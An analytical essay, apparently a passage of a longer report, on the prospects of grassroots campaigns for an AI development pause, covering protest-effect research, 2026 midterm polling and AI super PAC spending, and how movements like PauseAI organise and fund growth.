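People remember movements that changed something, so a list of famous cases will make success look more common than it is. Suppose 100 movements grow quickly and ten of them win a national law within five years. A writer who studies only those ten will find that fast growth always came before victory, even though only 10% of the fast-growing movements succeeded. The ten may also have had broad coalitions and good slogans, but nobody can tell whether these helped without checking how many of the other 90 had them.

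Harrison's cases have this problem because he looked for technologies that people had managed to restrain. He was answering Mustafa Suleyman, an AI executive whose book *The Coming Wave* argues that societies almost never hold back powerful general-purpose technologies. A few counterexamples can show that restraint is possible, but not how likely it is. The four movements compared at the start of this section are also famous partly because they won something. The Iraq protests add one failure, but to estimate how often movements fail, researchers need to follow many of them regardless of how they ended.

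Choosing a late starting date also makes successes look faster. Meyer gives the example of the 1965 march at Selma, Alabama, which people often present as leading to the Voting Rights Act. The march built on the Montgomery bus boycott a decade earlier, which in turn built on a Supreme Court ruling that rested on nearly 20 years of lawsuits. Opposition to GM crops took three years to succeed if counted from 1996, but well over a decade if counted from the first campaigners.

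People have warned about advanced AI for decades, so campaigners for a pause may already have some of the experts and arguments that earlier movements spent years acquiring. But they have much less of the legal framework that let Britain change its climate target so quickly.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI is worth far more than most of the technologies in Harrison's list. In 2023 he thought AI companies were probably lobbying less than the biotech industry had, and he put OpenAI's value at around $30 billion. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, nearly 50 times as much, so his reassurance about the companies' resources is out of date. AI companies also differ from CFC makers such as DuPont, which came to support a treaty once it saw that a ban would create a market for its substitutes.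 An AI company has no obvious substitute for a more capable model.

The nuclear treaties show that military rivals can reach agreements. But by the 1980s each superpower could already destroy the other many times over, so giving up some missiles barely weakened either. A government that expects AI to give the leading country a decisive advantage would risk much more by stopping, particularly if it suspected a rival of continuing in secret. The United States also had a strong reason to limit CFCs whatever other countries did. Harrison cites an estimate that acting alone would have brought it $3.5 trillion in benefits for $21 billion in costs. Governments might see a similar reason to limit AI if they believed that building it would endanger their own citizens first, but so far they have mostly tried to build it faster.

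The number of countries that must agree may be the largest difference. The 1987 missile treaty needed two signatures. A pause would need the United States and China, and probably any other country to which a company could move its training. If each government had a 70% chance of agreeing and decided independently, the chance that all would agree would be 49% for two governments and only 17% for five. But governments influence each other, so an agreement between the two leading powers could bring in the rest, or one refusal could give the others an excuse to refuse too.

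The ban on nuclear testing shows how long a wider agreement can take. Campaigns against testing began in the 1950s, but governments concluded a comprehensive treaty only in 1996. The US Senate then refused to ratify it, but 186 countries have signed, and Cortright says the treaty works as a moratorium in practice. It has 321 monitoring stations to detect secret explosions. Distant stations like these could not detect an AI training run, because it produces no explosion.

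## Does public pressure change what governments do about AI?

Historians still dispute how much the nuclear freeze campaign influenced Reagan, because the worries that lead people to protest can also change policy directly. To isolate a march's effect, researchers need a factor that affects turnout but is unrelated to politics, and a few have used the weather.

### What rain did to the Tea Party

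The Tea Party, an American conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, the day tax returns were due. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2013) compared counties where it rained that day with counties where it stayed dry, because rain keeps people at home whatever their politics. It also adjusted for each county's usual chance of rain, so that the remaining differences in rainfall were due to chance. Comparing towns with large and small rallies would have revealed little about the rallies' effect, since conservative towns would have both bigger rallies and more Republican voters.

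The effect of one more protester is then

extra votes per protester = (votes in dry counties − votes in wet counties) ÷ (protesters in dry counties − protesters in wet counties)

"Do Political Protests Matter? Evidence from the Tea Party Movement" compares counties where it rained on the day of the April 2009 rallies with counties that stayed dry. It estimates that each extra protester added between seven and 14 Republican votes in the 2010 congressional elections. For example, if the average dry county had 400 more protesters than the average wet one and later cast 4,000 more Republican votes, each extra protester would account for ten votes. Dry counties also had stronger local Tea Party groups afterwards, and members of Congress whose districts had seen large rallies voted more conservatively. Since one protester has only one vote, most of the effect on the elections must have come from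 people whom the protesters persuaded or organised over the next 19 months.

Comparing Tea Party rallies held in rainy and dry weather gives much better evidence than a list of famous marches, but the Tea Party had unusual advantages. A major party was ready to adopt its cause, and its supporters could help simply by voting Republican. No large party in Britain or the United States campaigns for a pause in AI development. Besides reducing attendance, rain also shortens speeches, ruins photographs and sends people home before they sign up for anything, so the result describes the value of a successful first rally rather than of each additional attendee.

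In *Every Day Is Earth Day* (2023), Hungerman and Moorthy applied the same method to the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970. Where the weather was bad that day, people were less supportive of environmental protection 10 to 20 years later. An effect that slow would be of little use to campaigners who expect transformative AI soon.

Most protests may not shift votes or legislators. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) followed 14 American movements between 2017 and 2022. They found that protests set off a lot of online activity but almost no change in people's political views or votes, except for the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after the murder of George Floyd. Rallies can shift votes and legislators, as the Tea Party's did, but campaigners shouldn't assume that their own will.

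### The 3.5% rule

Campaigners often cite a different finding, the 3.5% rule. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who had studied more than 300 campaigns of the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries with Maria Stephan, noticed that none had failed once 3.5% of the population took an active part at its peak. The number of people needed is

people needed = 0.035 × population

To reach 3.5% of the population, a movement would need 2.4 million people in Britain, which has about 69 million, and 11.9 million in the United States, which has about 340 million. If the London marches kept doubling every seven months from 300 people in February 2026, they would reach 2.4 million in autumn 2033. Under the figures given by Miller's critic, they would reach it in late 2036.

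The campaigns Chenoweth counted aimed to overthrow a government or win independence for a territory, not to pass a law. In a 2020 paper of cautions about the 3.5% rule, Chenoweth stressed this and called the figure a description of past campaigns rather than a guide for new ones. Few campaigns have reached 3.5%, and most successful campaigns fell short of it. Chenoweth also identified two that failed despite reaching it, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain after 2011. Organisation, leadership and momentum may matter as much as the number of participants.

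Mass protest also works differently against a dictator than against an elected government. When millions of people refuse to cooperate with a dictator, soldiers and officials may stop obeying orders, partly because they have relatives in the crowd. A British prime minister who faces 2.4 million marchers still has an army and a majority in Parliament, and mainly needs to worry about the next election. American history shows no sign of a turnout threshold for passing laws either. Earth Day involved almost 10% of Americans, while the nuclear freeze movement's largest march drew less than 0.5%.

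### Agreeing with a rule and voting for it

Most voters favour AI regulation, whether or not the issue would decide their vote. In May 2026, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*. A later AP-NORC poll, reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly.

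Support looks much weaker when pollsters ask about AI alongside other issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. That put it eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and far behind the economy at 84%. KSAT's *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters wanted the next Congress to make new AI laws a high priority, compared with 8 in 10 for the cost of living. When RMG Research asked voters in February to name the most important political issue in their own words, AI was not among the ten subjects listed in Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026).

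The number of voters who would switch candidates over AI can matter more than the number who want stricter rules. In a hypothetical district of 300,000 voters, 70% want stricter AI rules and 30% don't. If 2% of the majority would switch candidates over the issue, that is 4,200 votes. If 5% of the minority would switch, that is 4,500. A candidate who wants to win would side with the minority, even though it is less than half the size.

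AI has been rising among voters' priorities, though. Navigator, a polling project run by two firms that advise progressive campaigners, asks voters to pick the five issues that matter most for the president and Congress. In December 2025, only 7% included AI, according to Navigator Research's *2025 Wrapped* (2025). That figure reportedly rose to 21% within a year. With samples of about 1,000, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a 14-point rise. The rise also supports the AI Futures Project's suspicion that the survey it had been tracking missed a real change. But 21% would have ranked eleventh of 22 issues in December, just behind housing, and voters who pick AI as one of their five issues may still base their vote on the other four.

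Blue Rose Research (2026) found a similar pattern in January, when AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the previous year than any other.

Politicians can only respond to a change in public opinion if they have noticed it. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Inflation was on 93% of their lists, and AI or data centres on 6%. These staff advise legislators on which letters to worry about, so most offices were probably planning the year on the assumption that AI would not lose them votes.

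### What the exit polls can show

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 tested that assumption. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres, or possibly AI and data centres together, "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called the issue a "major" factor, for a total of 56%. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the issue as AI and data centres, while Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* mentions only data centres. Even if the issue included AI, the 56% doesn't show how many voters were thinking of their electricity bills and how many were thinking of superintelligence.

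The question also let people name as many major factors as they liked, so a lifelong Democrat could name data centres as one and still vote as she would have anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so party loyalty counted for more than their opposition.

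Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. That makes it more likely that the issue won Democrats some votes. But Trump loudly supported data centres, so people who had already turned against him may have turned against data centres as a result.

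### A national swing hides the effect of one issue

Democrats were heading for large gains whatever candidates said about AI. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and that voters were angry about prices and the war with Iran. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 42% of voters considered their vote a vote against Trump, while 22% considered it a vote for him. In September, a Marist poll reported in Texas Public Radio's *Poll* (2026) put Democrats 12 points ahead, a swing of 13 points since the 2024 presidential election.

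So a Democrat who campaigned on AI safety and won may have won because she was a Democrat. The useful comparison is with similar Democrats who ignored the subject:

effect of the issue = (swing in races where Democrats used it) − (swing in similar races where they didn't)

If Democrats who campaigned against data centres gained 15 points on 2024 and comparable Democrats who did not gained 13, the issue added two points and the national mood explains the other 13. Even two points would be an overestimate if candidates raised the issue mainly where data centres were already unpopular.

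No one seems to have published such a comparison, but several results fit the national swing better than a vote about AI. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans in close races lost, whether they were backed by money from supporters or opponents of stricter AI rules. If voters had mainly rewarded caution about AI, the Republicans backed by supporters of stricter rules should have done better. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott and Attorney General Ken Paxton both turned against data centres before the election and lost, though voters may not have believed them. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott, said his halt to new permits existed "in name only", and the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some.

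South Carolina is the best case for the opposite view. Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points after her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". The swing against her was larger than the national one. But swings differ between states, and Trump had picked Graham for the race, which probably hurt her in a year when so many people were voting against him.

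Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. The polls before the vote make that hard to believe, but politicians act on what they think voters did. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive group in the House, called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". A Republican technology lobbyist told them that AI and data centres had certainly hurt her party. If enough members of Congress believe that AI swayed voters, they may regulate it to protect their seats, whether or not it decided any races.

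### Where the campaign money went

Three groups spent heavily on AI in the elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The figures for the first two groups below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The figures for Guardrails Alliance come from Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

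| Group | Aim | Main funders | Spending | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation under one national law | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled |
| Public First | Stricter regulation | Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other safety advocates | Over $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates won |
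| Guardrails Alliance | Defeating candidates whom the industry backs | Not reported | Over $1 million against each of two candidates; $300,000 for a third | Both targets lost and the third candidate won |

A group can raise its success rate by choosing candidates who will win anyway, so Leading the Future's rate of 85% is not necessarily better than Public First's 59%. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, examined election filings in late October and found that only 5% of the two large networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future lost most of its risky bets, including the $4.8 million that two committees linked to it spent on Graham. Its wins in safe seats are almost no evidence of what voters want, though the winners may be grateful for its support.

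The totals are uncertain too. Stan cites an independent tracker that counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, well below the $117 million or more in the table. The tracker and the groups may be counting different kinds of spending.

Guardrails Alliance began only in June, and its record consists of three candidates in two races. It opposed Aaron Flint, a Republican running in Montana in a terrible year for Republicans. It also opposed Jimmy Gomez, a sitting California Democrat, who lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, whom the group supported. The Gomez race is more interesting because the national swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat, though it could have many local causes.

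### Alex Bores's defeat

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act as a member of the New York State Assembly. The version the state legislature passed required AI companies with revenue above $100 million to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target in November 2025, and its early advertisements claimed the act would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs.

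The industry's attack on Bores helped him at first. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, notes that he was nowhere near the front of a crowded field until the industry singled him out. By June, Leading the Future had spent over $8.1 million against him, more than 13 times what PauseAI says it has spent in total since 2023, and Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

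Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation. Nor does it show that industry money simply bought the win, since Bores had almost twice as much outside money on his side. But Leading the Future could gain something without changing voters' minds about AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, thinks it wanted to frighten other legislators out of "sticking their necks out" on AI safety. State legislators who hope to run for Congress now know that writing an AI law could attract an $8 million campaign against them, but also $15 million in support.

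### An argument about bills is not a mandate for a pause

Voters gave campaigners a real success by rejecting data centres, but that is a different demand from a pause. When the survey published by Talking Points Memo asked people to explain their views in their own words, 28% of answers mentioned environmental damage, 15% quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry, and the example the researchers quote is a plea for better regulation before "massive full scale deployment". Some of those people might support a pause, but they were far outnumbered.

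Voters' support also depended heavily on the remedy proposed. In December 2025, *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) tested two replies to an argument for building more data centres. A call to build them in a way that protected consumers and the environment and made technology companies pay their share beat the argument for building by 44 points. A call to slow or stop construction beat it by only four. Opposition has grown since then. In the same survey, 36% of people favoured a local data centre and 32% opposed one, but by August 65% of the Talking Points Memo sample was against one. The slow-or-stop message would probably do better today, but neither message mentioned halting AI development.

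Candidates also promised less than a halt to training frontier AI. Casar wants the new House majority to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives" from AI billionaires, and Senator Ed Markey looks forward to issuing subpoenas to technology executives. Analysts quoted in The Free Press Journal expected tighter oversight rather than broad bans.

Pressure for a slowdown has so far had less effect on Trump. In the AP-NORC poll on the speed of AI, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, but he still opposed slowing development, arguing that this would give China an advantage. Abbott, by contrast, changed course when the backlash became an issue in his own race, a year after he had called Texas the future "epicenter of AI development."

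Anger over data centres might still lead to support for a pause. CBS News found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre nearby, so the two concerns overlap. A pollster could test how much they overlap by asking the same voters whether they would accept slower medical and economic progress, or the risk of a Chinese lead, in return for a pause. Until someone does, campaigners who tell a minister that November's results show support for a pause will be easy to contradict.

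### How the industry pushes back

A movement that threatens an industry usually provokes countermobilisation, organised opposition that grows in response to it. In AI, insiders in state legislatures provoked the industry before the street movement was large enough to do so. Leading the Future started in August 2025, when the marches for a pause were still drawing dozens of people. Its funders were worried about a series of state laws. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook, also set up a super PAC, partly to counter state regulation. Public First followed months later in response to Leading the Future.

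The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few companies can often defeat a public that outnumbers them. Suppose an AI rule would cost five companies $2 billion each and would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $30 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion, so the rule is worth having. But if a $10 million campaign lowers the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point, a single company saves an expected $20 million and has good reason to pay for it. A citizen whose $20 donation raises the chance by one in ten million gains an expected thousandth of a cent, so most people will sensibly leave the work to others.

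Movements exist because many people give time and money out of conviction or fear. Companies, meanwhile, have the most political influence when few people are paying attention. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements supported a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, without mentioning AI, promising instead "American technology investment" and victory over China. By autumn, when AI was prominent and unpopular, the network had moved most of its money to safe seats and Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Growing public attention to AI has therefore already made it harder to oppose regulation openly.

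The industry's less visible route is a federal law that overrides state AI laws. In 2025, Republicans tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. When supporters of a ban tried again with a defence bill, more than 250 groups objected and campaigners sent Congress over 61,000 petition messages, according to Demand Progress' *Poll*. Trump then used his own powers, threatening in December to withhold federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered too restrictive, according to Reyner (2025) in *Fabrizio Poll*.

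Both sides of the dispute over overriding state AI laws claim public support. Demand Progress, which campaigns against overriding them, found in November 2025 that 70% of Democratic voters wanted their leaders to oppose it. Three weeks later, a poll for the group Building America's Future found that voters preferred a single national standard to separate state rules by 53% to 33%, and that Kamala Harris's voters agreed by a double-digit margin. The first question was about stopping states from acting, and the second was about having one clear rule. Most voters had probably never thought about the subject, so their answers depended heavily on the wording. Legislators can therefore cite whichever poll supports the position their donors prefer.

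The industry is divided, which weakens the analogy with Olson's companies. Public First gets significant support from Anthropic, and without it Bores and several successful candidates would have had far less help. But NDTV Profit describes the funders on both sides as largely from the tech industry and as unabashed promoters of AI. Public First wants safeguards on an industry that continues to grow, so campaigners for a pause can't assume it would fund a campaign for a law stopping Anthropic from training its next model. They also have no comparable fund of their own.

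Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million left and says it will spend again in 2028. Before then, it may achieve more through the new Congress than it did in the election. Many Democrats and Republicans want some federal AI law, and a bill with popular protections for children or consumers could also contain a clause cancelling stricter state rules. To block that little-known clause, campaigners would have to oppose a popular bill.

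## What organisation does rapid growth require?

Campaigners who want to stop a little-known clause in a popular AI bill might have only a few days to agree on a position, explain it to supporters and get them to contact legislators. A campaign that has grown quickly can fail at this even with many supporters, because those supporters have never had to make a decision together.

### Why a large crowd can get stuck

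The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that a huge march today may reflect much less ability to act than an equally large one did in 1963. The organisers of that year's March on Washington spent months hiring buses, finding a sound system and settling arguments between rival civil rights groups, including one over what a speaker could say. By the day of the march, they had learned to work together and resolve disagreements. Social media lets people gather a crowd of the same size within days, but without that practice.

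One of her cases is the occupation of Gezi Park in Istanbul. In May 2013, a small group tried to stop the Turkish government from building on the park. Police violence against them brought out far larger crowds, who used Twitter to spread news and ask for supplies. The occupiers soon had free food, a library and a clinic. But when the government offered to talk, the occupiers had no elected leaders and no agreed way to choose any. In mid-June, the prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, offered to wait for a court ruling on the project and then hold a referendum. People debated the offer in groups around the park, but nobody could make a decision that bound everyone. Many stayed, and police cleared the park on 15 June.

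Tufekci calls it a tactical freeze when a movement keeps repeating the action that first brought people together because it has no accepted way to choose another. A larger march therefore doesn't necessarily make a pause campaign better at lobbying or negotiating.

A movement without leaders also has advantages. Police can't cripple it by arresting a few people, and many of the Gezi occupiers distrusted parties and formal organisations. Better organisation might not have saved them from a government that was willing to use force. The protest also partly succeeded, since the park survived.

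### Moyer's four roles

Bill Moyer, an American activist and trainer, thought that movements also stall when everyone does the same kind of work. In early 1978 he met opponents of a nuclear power station at Seabrook, New Hampshire, where police had arrested more than 1,400 protesters the previous year. The opponents had helped make nuclear power a national issue but were dejected because construction was continuing. Moyer came to believe that activists often despair soon after a movement takes off, just when the slower work of winning over the majority should begin.

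Bill Moyer's *Doing Democracy* (2001) describes four roles that a movement has to fill. The AI examples in the table come from da Rui and Fournes, who apply his scheme to their own field.

| Role | Work | AI examples | Likely result if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Shows that the cause fits values most people share | AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; science communicator Rob Miles | The public sees campaigners as a fringe group |
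| Rebel | Uses protest and disruption to force attention to a problem | Groups that build on general hostility to AI | Politicians can ignore the issue |
| Change agent | Trains and organises ordinary people and builds coalitions | PauseAI | Concern fades before it becomes lasting pressure |
| Reformer | Turns demands into laws and official policy | ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Protesters win attention but no rule |

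One role can also displace the others. If the Seabrook activists had responded to their disappointment only with more disruptive protests, they might have driven away the cautious majority they still needed.

One organisation may struggle to be both rebel and reformer. Formosa Deportiva describes how Pull the Plug members entered a London hotel where technology executives were dining, unfurled a banner and shouted until staff wrestled them out. A group that does this will find it harder to get invited to brief those executives or their friends in government. PauseAI also holds protests, but it uses them to show how many people support it and keeps its distance from rebel groups.

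Da Rui and Fournes reasonably call Moyer's scheme a practical guide rather than a law. It is hard to test, because someone who knows that a movement failed can nearly always find a role it neglected. PauseAI also has an interest in a theory that makes its own work the missing piece. And the roles don't always need separate organisations. Many opponents of data centres won by recruiting their neighbours, speaking at hearings and drafting ballot measures themselves.

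### Three ways to organise growth

A campaign can grow by hiring central staff, by forming a federation of local chapters with common rules, or by letting independent groups use its name if they accept its principles.

Pull the Plug calls itself a grassroots movement but depends heavily on a central team. Its *About Us* page lists five people, who handle campaigns, fundraising, media, writing and technology. PauseAI is a federation. In *Memo*, Grace (2026) proposed a much looser group, Firebell. People would join by endorsing one statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency, then choose their own ways to spread the word, from holding dinners to ringing bells outside AI companies. Grace hopes that a single statement would stop the message from drifting, but she had not settled the wording when she published the proposal in November.

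| | Central staff | Federation | Independent groups with shared principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of growth | Slow, because the centre must hire people | Faster once chapters can train others | Fastest, because anyone can start a group |
| Speed of decisions | Fast | Fast if the centre can decide alone, slow if it must consult chapters | Fast within a group, very slow for the whole movement |
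| Consistency | High | Fairly high if the centre can enforce its rules | Low |
| Cost to the centre | High | Moderate | Low |
| Resistance to takeover | Weak if one funder or a small board controls it | The centre can expel a captured chapter, but someone could capture the centre | Nobody can capture the whole, but anyone can misuse the name |

There is some evidence that consistency affects politicians. *A case for nonviolent protest* (Ozden, 2021) describes an experiment in which Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed protests to Belgian politicians. The size of a protest and the unity of its message influenced their reactions most. Ozden notes that the politicians knew researchers were testing them, so they may have reacted differently than they would to a real protest.

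A campaign's risk of takeover can also depend on who funds it. Pull the Plug's organisers told the Guardian that the campaign has an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. There is no sign that this person steers the campaign, but supporters can't judge the funder's interests without knowing who it is.

### How Extinction Rebellion lost control of its name

Extinction Rebellion let anyone who accepted its ten principles act in its name. Because nobody had to approve new groups, the movement spread across Britain and to dozens of other countries within about a year of its launch in 2018.

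In October 2019, a few members planned to stop London Underground trains during the morning rush. Most members who voted in an informal poll opposed the plan, but nobody had the authority to forbid it. On 17 October protesters climbed onto trains, and at Canning Town station furious passengers dragged them down. Much of the news that day was about climate campaigners disrupting the electric trains that people take to work.

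Other events may also have contributed to the movement's decline. Britain had adopted its net zero target four months before that morning, which may have made the problem seem less urgent, and the pandemic soon prevented large gatherings. But the group was slow to change tactics. Its British branch waited until the start of 2023 to announce that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic and try to attract larger, more varied crowds.

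Extinction Rebellion may still have been very good value. Ozden estimated that each pound it spent prevented about 12 times as much greenhouse gas as a pound given to Clean Air Task Force, a highly recommended climate charity. The estimate ranged from 0.4 to 32 times, and Ozden warned that having worked for Extinction Rebellion might have biased it. If the middle of that range is right, a movement can achieve a lot in a short life. Campaigners with a close deadline might accept a similar decline if they won a binding decision first.

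### How PauseAI became a federation

PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, ran it as an online network of volunteers. About 20 people shaped its direction, with different members attending each meeting. In December 2025, PauseAI began replacing this arrangement with a small paid executive team under Maxime Fournes. The team answers to a board, and senior volunteers and chapter leaders give advice through a council. This should make decisions faster, but volunteers now have less say in them.

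Under the federation's charter, every chapter adopts the same mission, values, public positions and code of conduct, which it can add to but not contradict. Each chapter also signs a licence to use the PauseAI name, which the global organisation can revoke. As of mid-2026, PauseAI was still trying to gain ownership of the chapters' web domains and social media accounts, so that a breakaway chapter couldn't take its audience with it.

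PauseAI US shares the name but is outside this system. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post argued that the public will judge each organisation by what the other does, whatever disclaimers they publish. Another refused to donate to PauseAI while it shared the name and, in his view, played down its past links with PauseAI US. He objected to how the leader of PauseAI US had attacked him and others online. One of her employees defended her practice of confronting people who join AI companies. PauseAI cannot use the licence to settle this dispute.

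The federation trains organisers at conferences called PauseCon. About 80 people from 15 countries attended the one in Brussels in February 2026, and within weeks some of them had founded a Belgian chapter. The conference may be only part of the reason, since people who travel to Brussels for training are probably keen to organise already.

Another tool, Activoice, lets supporters send a personalised email to a politician in under a minute. A PauseAI Australia volunteer's first attempt at writing one from scratch took about six hours. The French chapter estimates that supporters used Activoice to send more than 1,000 emails in one campaign. Politicians who know how little effort each message took may give it less weight. Da Rui and Fournes reply that legislators care more about the number of messages than about how well written they are. The tool has also given PauseAI its first actual count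 of participants in a campaign.

Young chapters remain fragile, and some closed when one or two volunteers became busy or moved away. PauseAI France is stronger, with more than 100 paying members and its own paid staff. We can't yet tell how much the federation has helped, because chapters had planned most of PauseAI's visible successes of early 2026, including the February march, before the reorganisation.

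### What the money would pay for

PauseAI has spent under $600,000 since 2023, an average of about $200,000 a year. In June 2026, da Rui and Fournes set out three budgets for the future.

| Annual budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The present executive team and two conferences a year, with no increase in capacity |
| About $1 million | Directors of operations, policy and fundraising; two more regional organisers; money to start chapters, particularly in Asia |
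| About $3.5 million | Five regional organisers; senior public affairs staff; a content team; advertising; about ten times as much money for chapters |

PauseAI would therefore need about 50% more money each year just to survive than it has spent annually on average. In an earlier, undated plan, PauseAI said that with €600,000 it would hire several staff, including a policy director. By June 2026, that job was in the $1 million budget and still unfilled.

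Da Rui and Fournes said that the organisation's money would run out in October 2026. According to *One Year of PauseAI UK*, the global organisation could pay for the British branch only until the end of June. Both were still campaigning after those dates. Formosa Deportiva quoted Fournes as chief executive in October, and A News covered the British branch's march on 21 November. It isn't clear who paid. New supporters may have donated after the summer's alarming news, or a funder may have provided the money. The November march is weak evidence about the global organisation, since British campaigners now raise their own money.

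Four days after that march, Gates still described grassroots groups as very underfunded and said they could use more money within weeks. She founded a grassroots group herself, so she knows the field but is sympathetic to it. She also thinks a shortage of money can make groups too timid to act when they have a chance.

PauseAI US has had similar trouble. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money ask founder exec dir Holly Elmore*, Elmore (2024) wrote that she was caught off guard when a past funder left the group out of its main round of grants. A campaign that depends on a few large donors can lose much of its income through one donor's decision, however many volunteers it has.

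### Would ten times the money build a movement in two years?

Fournes is more than 80% confident that PauseAI could build "a large, aligned and effective movement in under two years" with ten times its resources. Ten times PauseAI's average annual spending would be about $2 million a year, which is between the two larger budgets in the table.

The claim is hard to check because he doesn't say how large the movement would be or what it would have to achieve. PauseAI may already have close to 10,000 supporters across its 17 countries, an average of about 590 in each, if it counts everyone who has signed up. Recruiting 10,000 committed volunteers in Britain alone, the number in Joseph Miller's plan, would be far harder. If the number of people who reliably turn up there, now 100, doubled every seven months, it would reach only about 1,080 after two years. To reach 10,000 by then, it would have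 to double every 3.6 months.

The best argument for Fournes's claim is that PauseAI already has more willing recruits than it can train. But about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, which adds up to only 4,800 in two years. If extra staff could welcome all of them, half did some work and half of those stayed, PauseAI would gain 1,200 lasting volunteers. To gain many more, it would also have to attract more applicants or persuade more of them to stay. The September news, which had little to do with PauseAI's budget, brought far more applicants for a while.

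Training also takes up much of the two years. If PauseAI needed four months to hire regional organisers and three more to prepare them, 17 months would remain. If each new local group then needed six months before it could help to start another, only two complete rounds of growth would fit into that time. If each round doubled the number of groups, ten times the money would produce four times as many groups. The number would grow faster if staff could start several groups at once, as long as each town had someone able to lead.

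PauseAI's past costs make growth look cheaper than it would be, because people did much of its work unpaid. Fournes points to how much PauseAI has achieved on so little money, but he himself worked full time without pay for two years. Few people can afford to do the same, so PauseAI would have to pay for much of the extra work.

His confidence also looks too high because the movement would have to be large, keep to its purpose and be effective. If these were independent, each would have to be about 93% likely for all three together to be 80% likely. They are probably linked, since a movement that keeps to its purpose may be more effective, but 80% still makes little allowance for common failures. Ozden, who favours more funding for protest groups, thinks highly effective ones are the exception. He proposed supporting groups in their first year or two, and specifically did not ask effective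 altruists, donors who try to do the most good with their money, to move £1 million or more into social movements.

Money would very probably make PauseAI larger and more reliable. It can quickly pay for salaries, software, travel, meeting rooms and advertising, and its fastest use may be to free an experienced volunteer from another job. But members still need time to learn whom they can trust and how to settle an argument. A local leader has to run several meetings, including some that go badly, before she can teach someone else. Journalists and legislators also need time to find out whether a campaign's claims are reliable.

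### What has to be ready before a surge

A campaign may get little notice before public interest surges, as happened in September 2026. Jacob Coxon's resignation post has had more than 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. In the week of his warning, PauseAI received 681 volunteer sign-ups, about 15 times its usual number and roughly one for every 250,000 views.

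A half-hour welcome call for each of those people would take about 340 hours, or a full working week for nearly ten people. With up to 20 newcomers on each call, 35 calls would be enough. PauseAI could hold them all within a week if it already had trained hosts who spoke the right languages, a list of useful first tasks and a record of who had responded. Without these, people who offer to help may hear nothing until the issue is out of the news.

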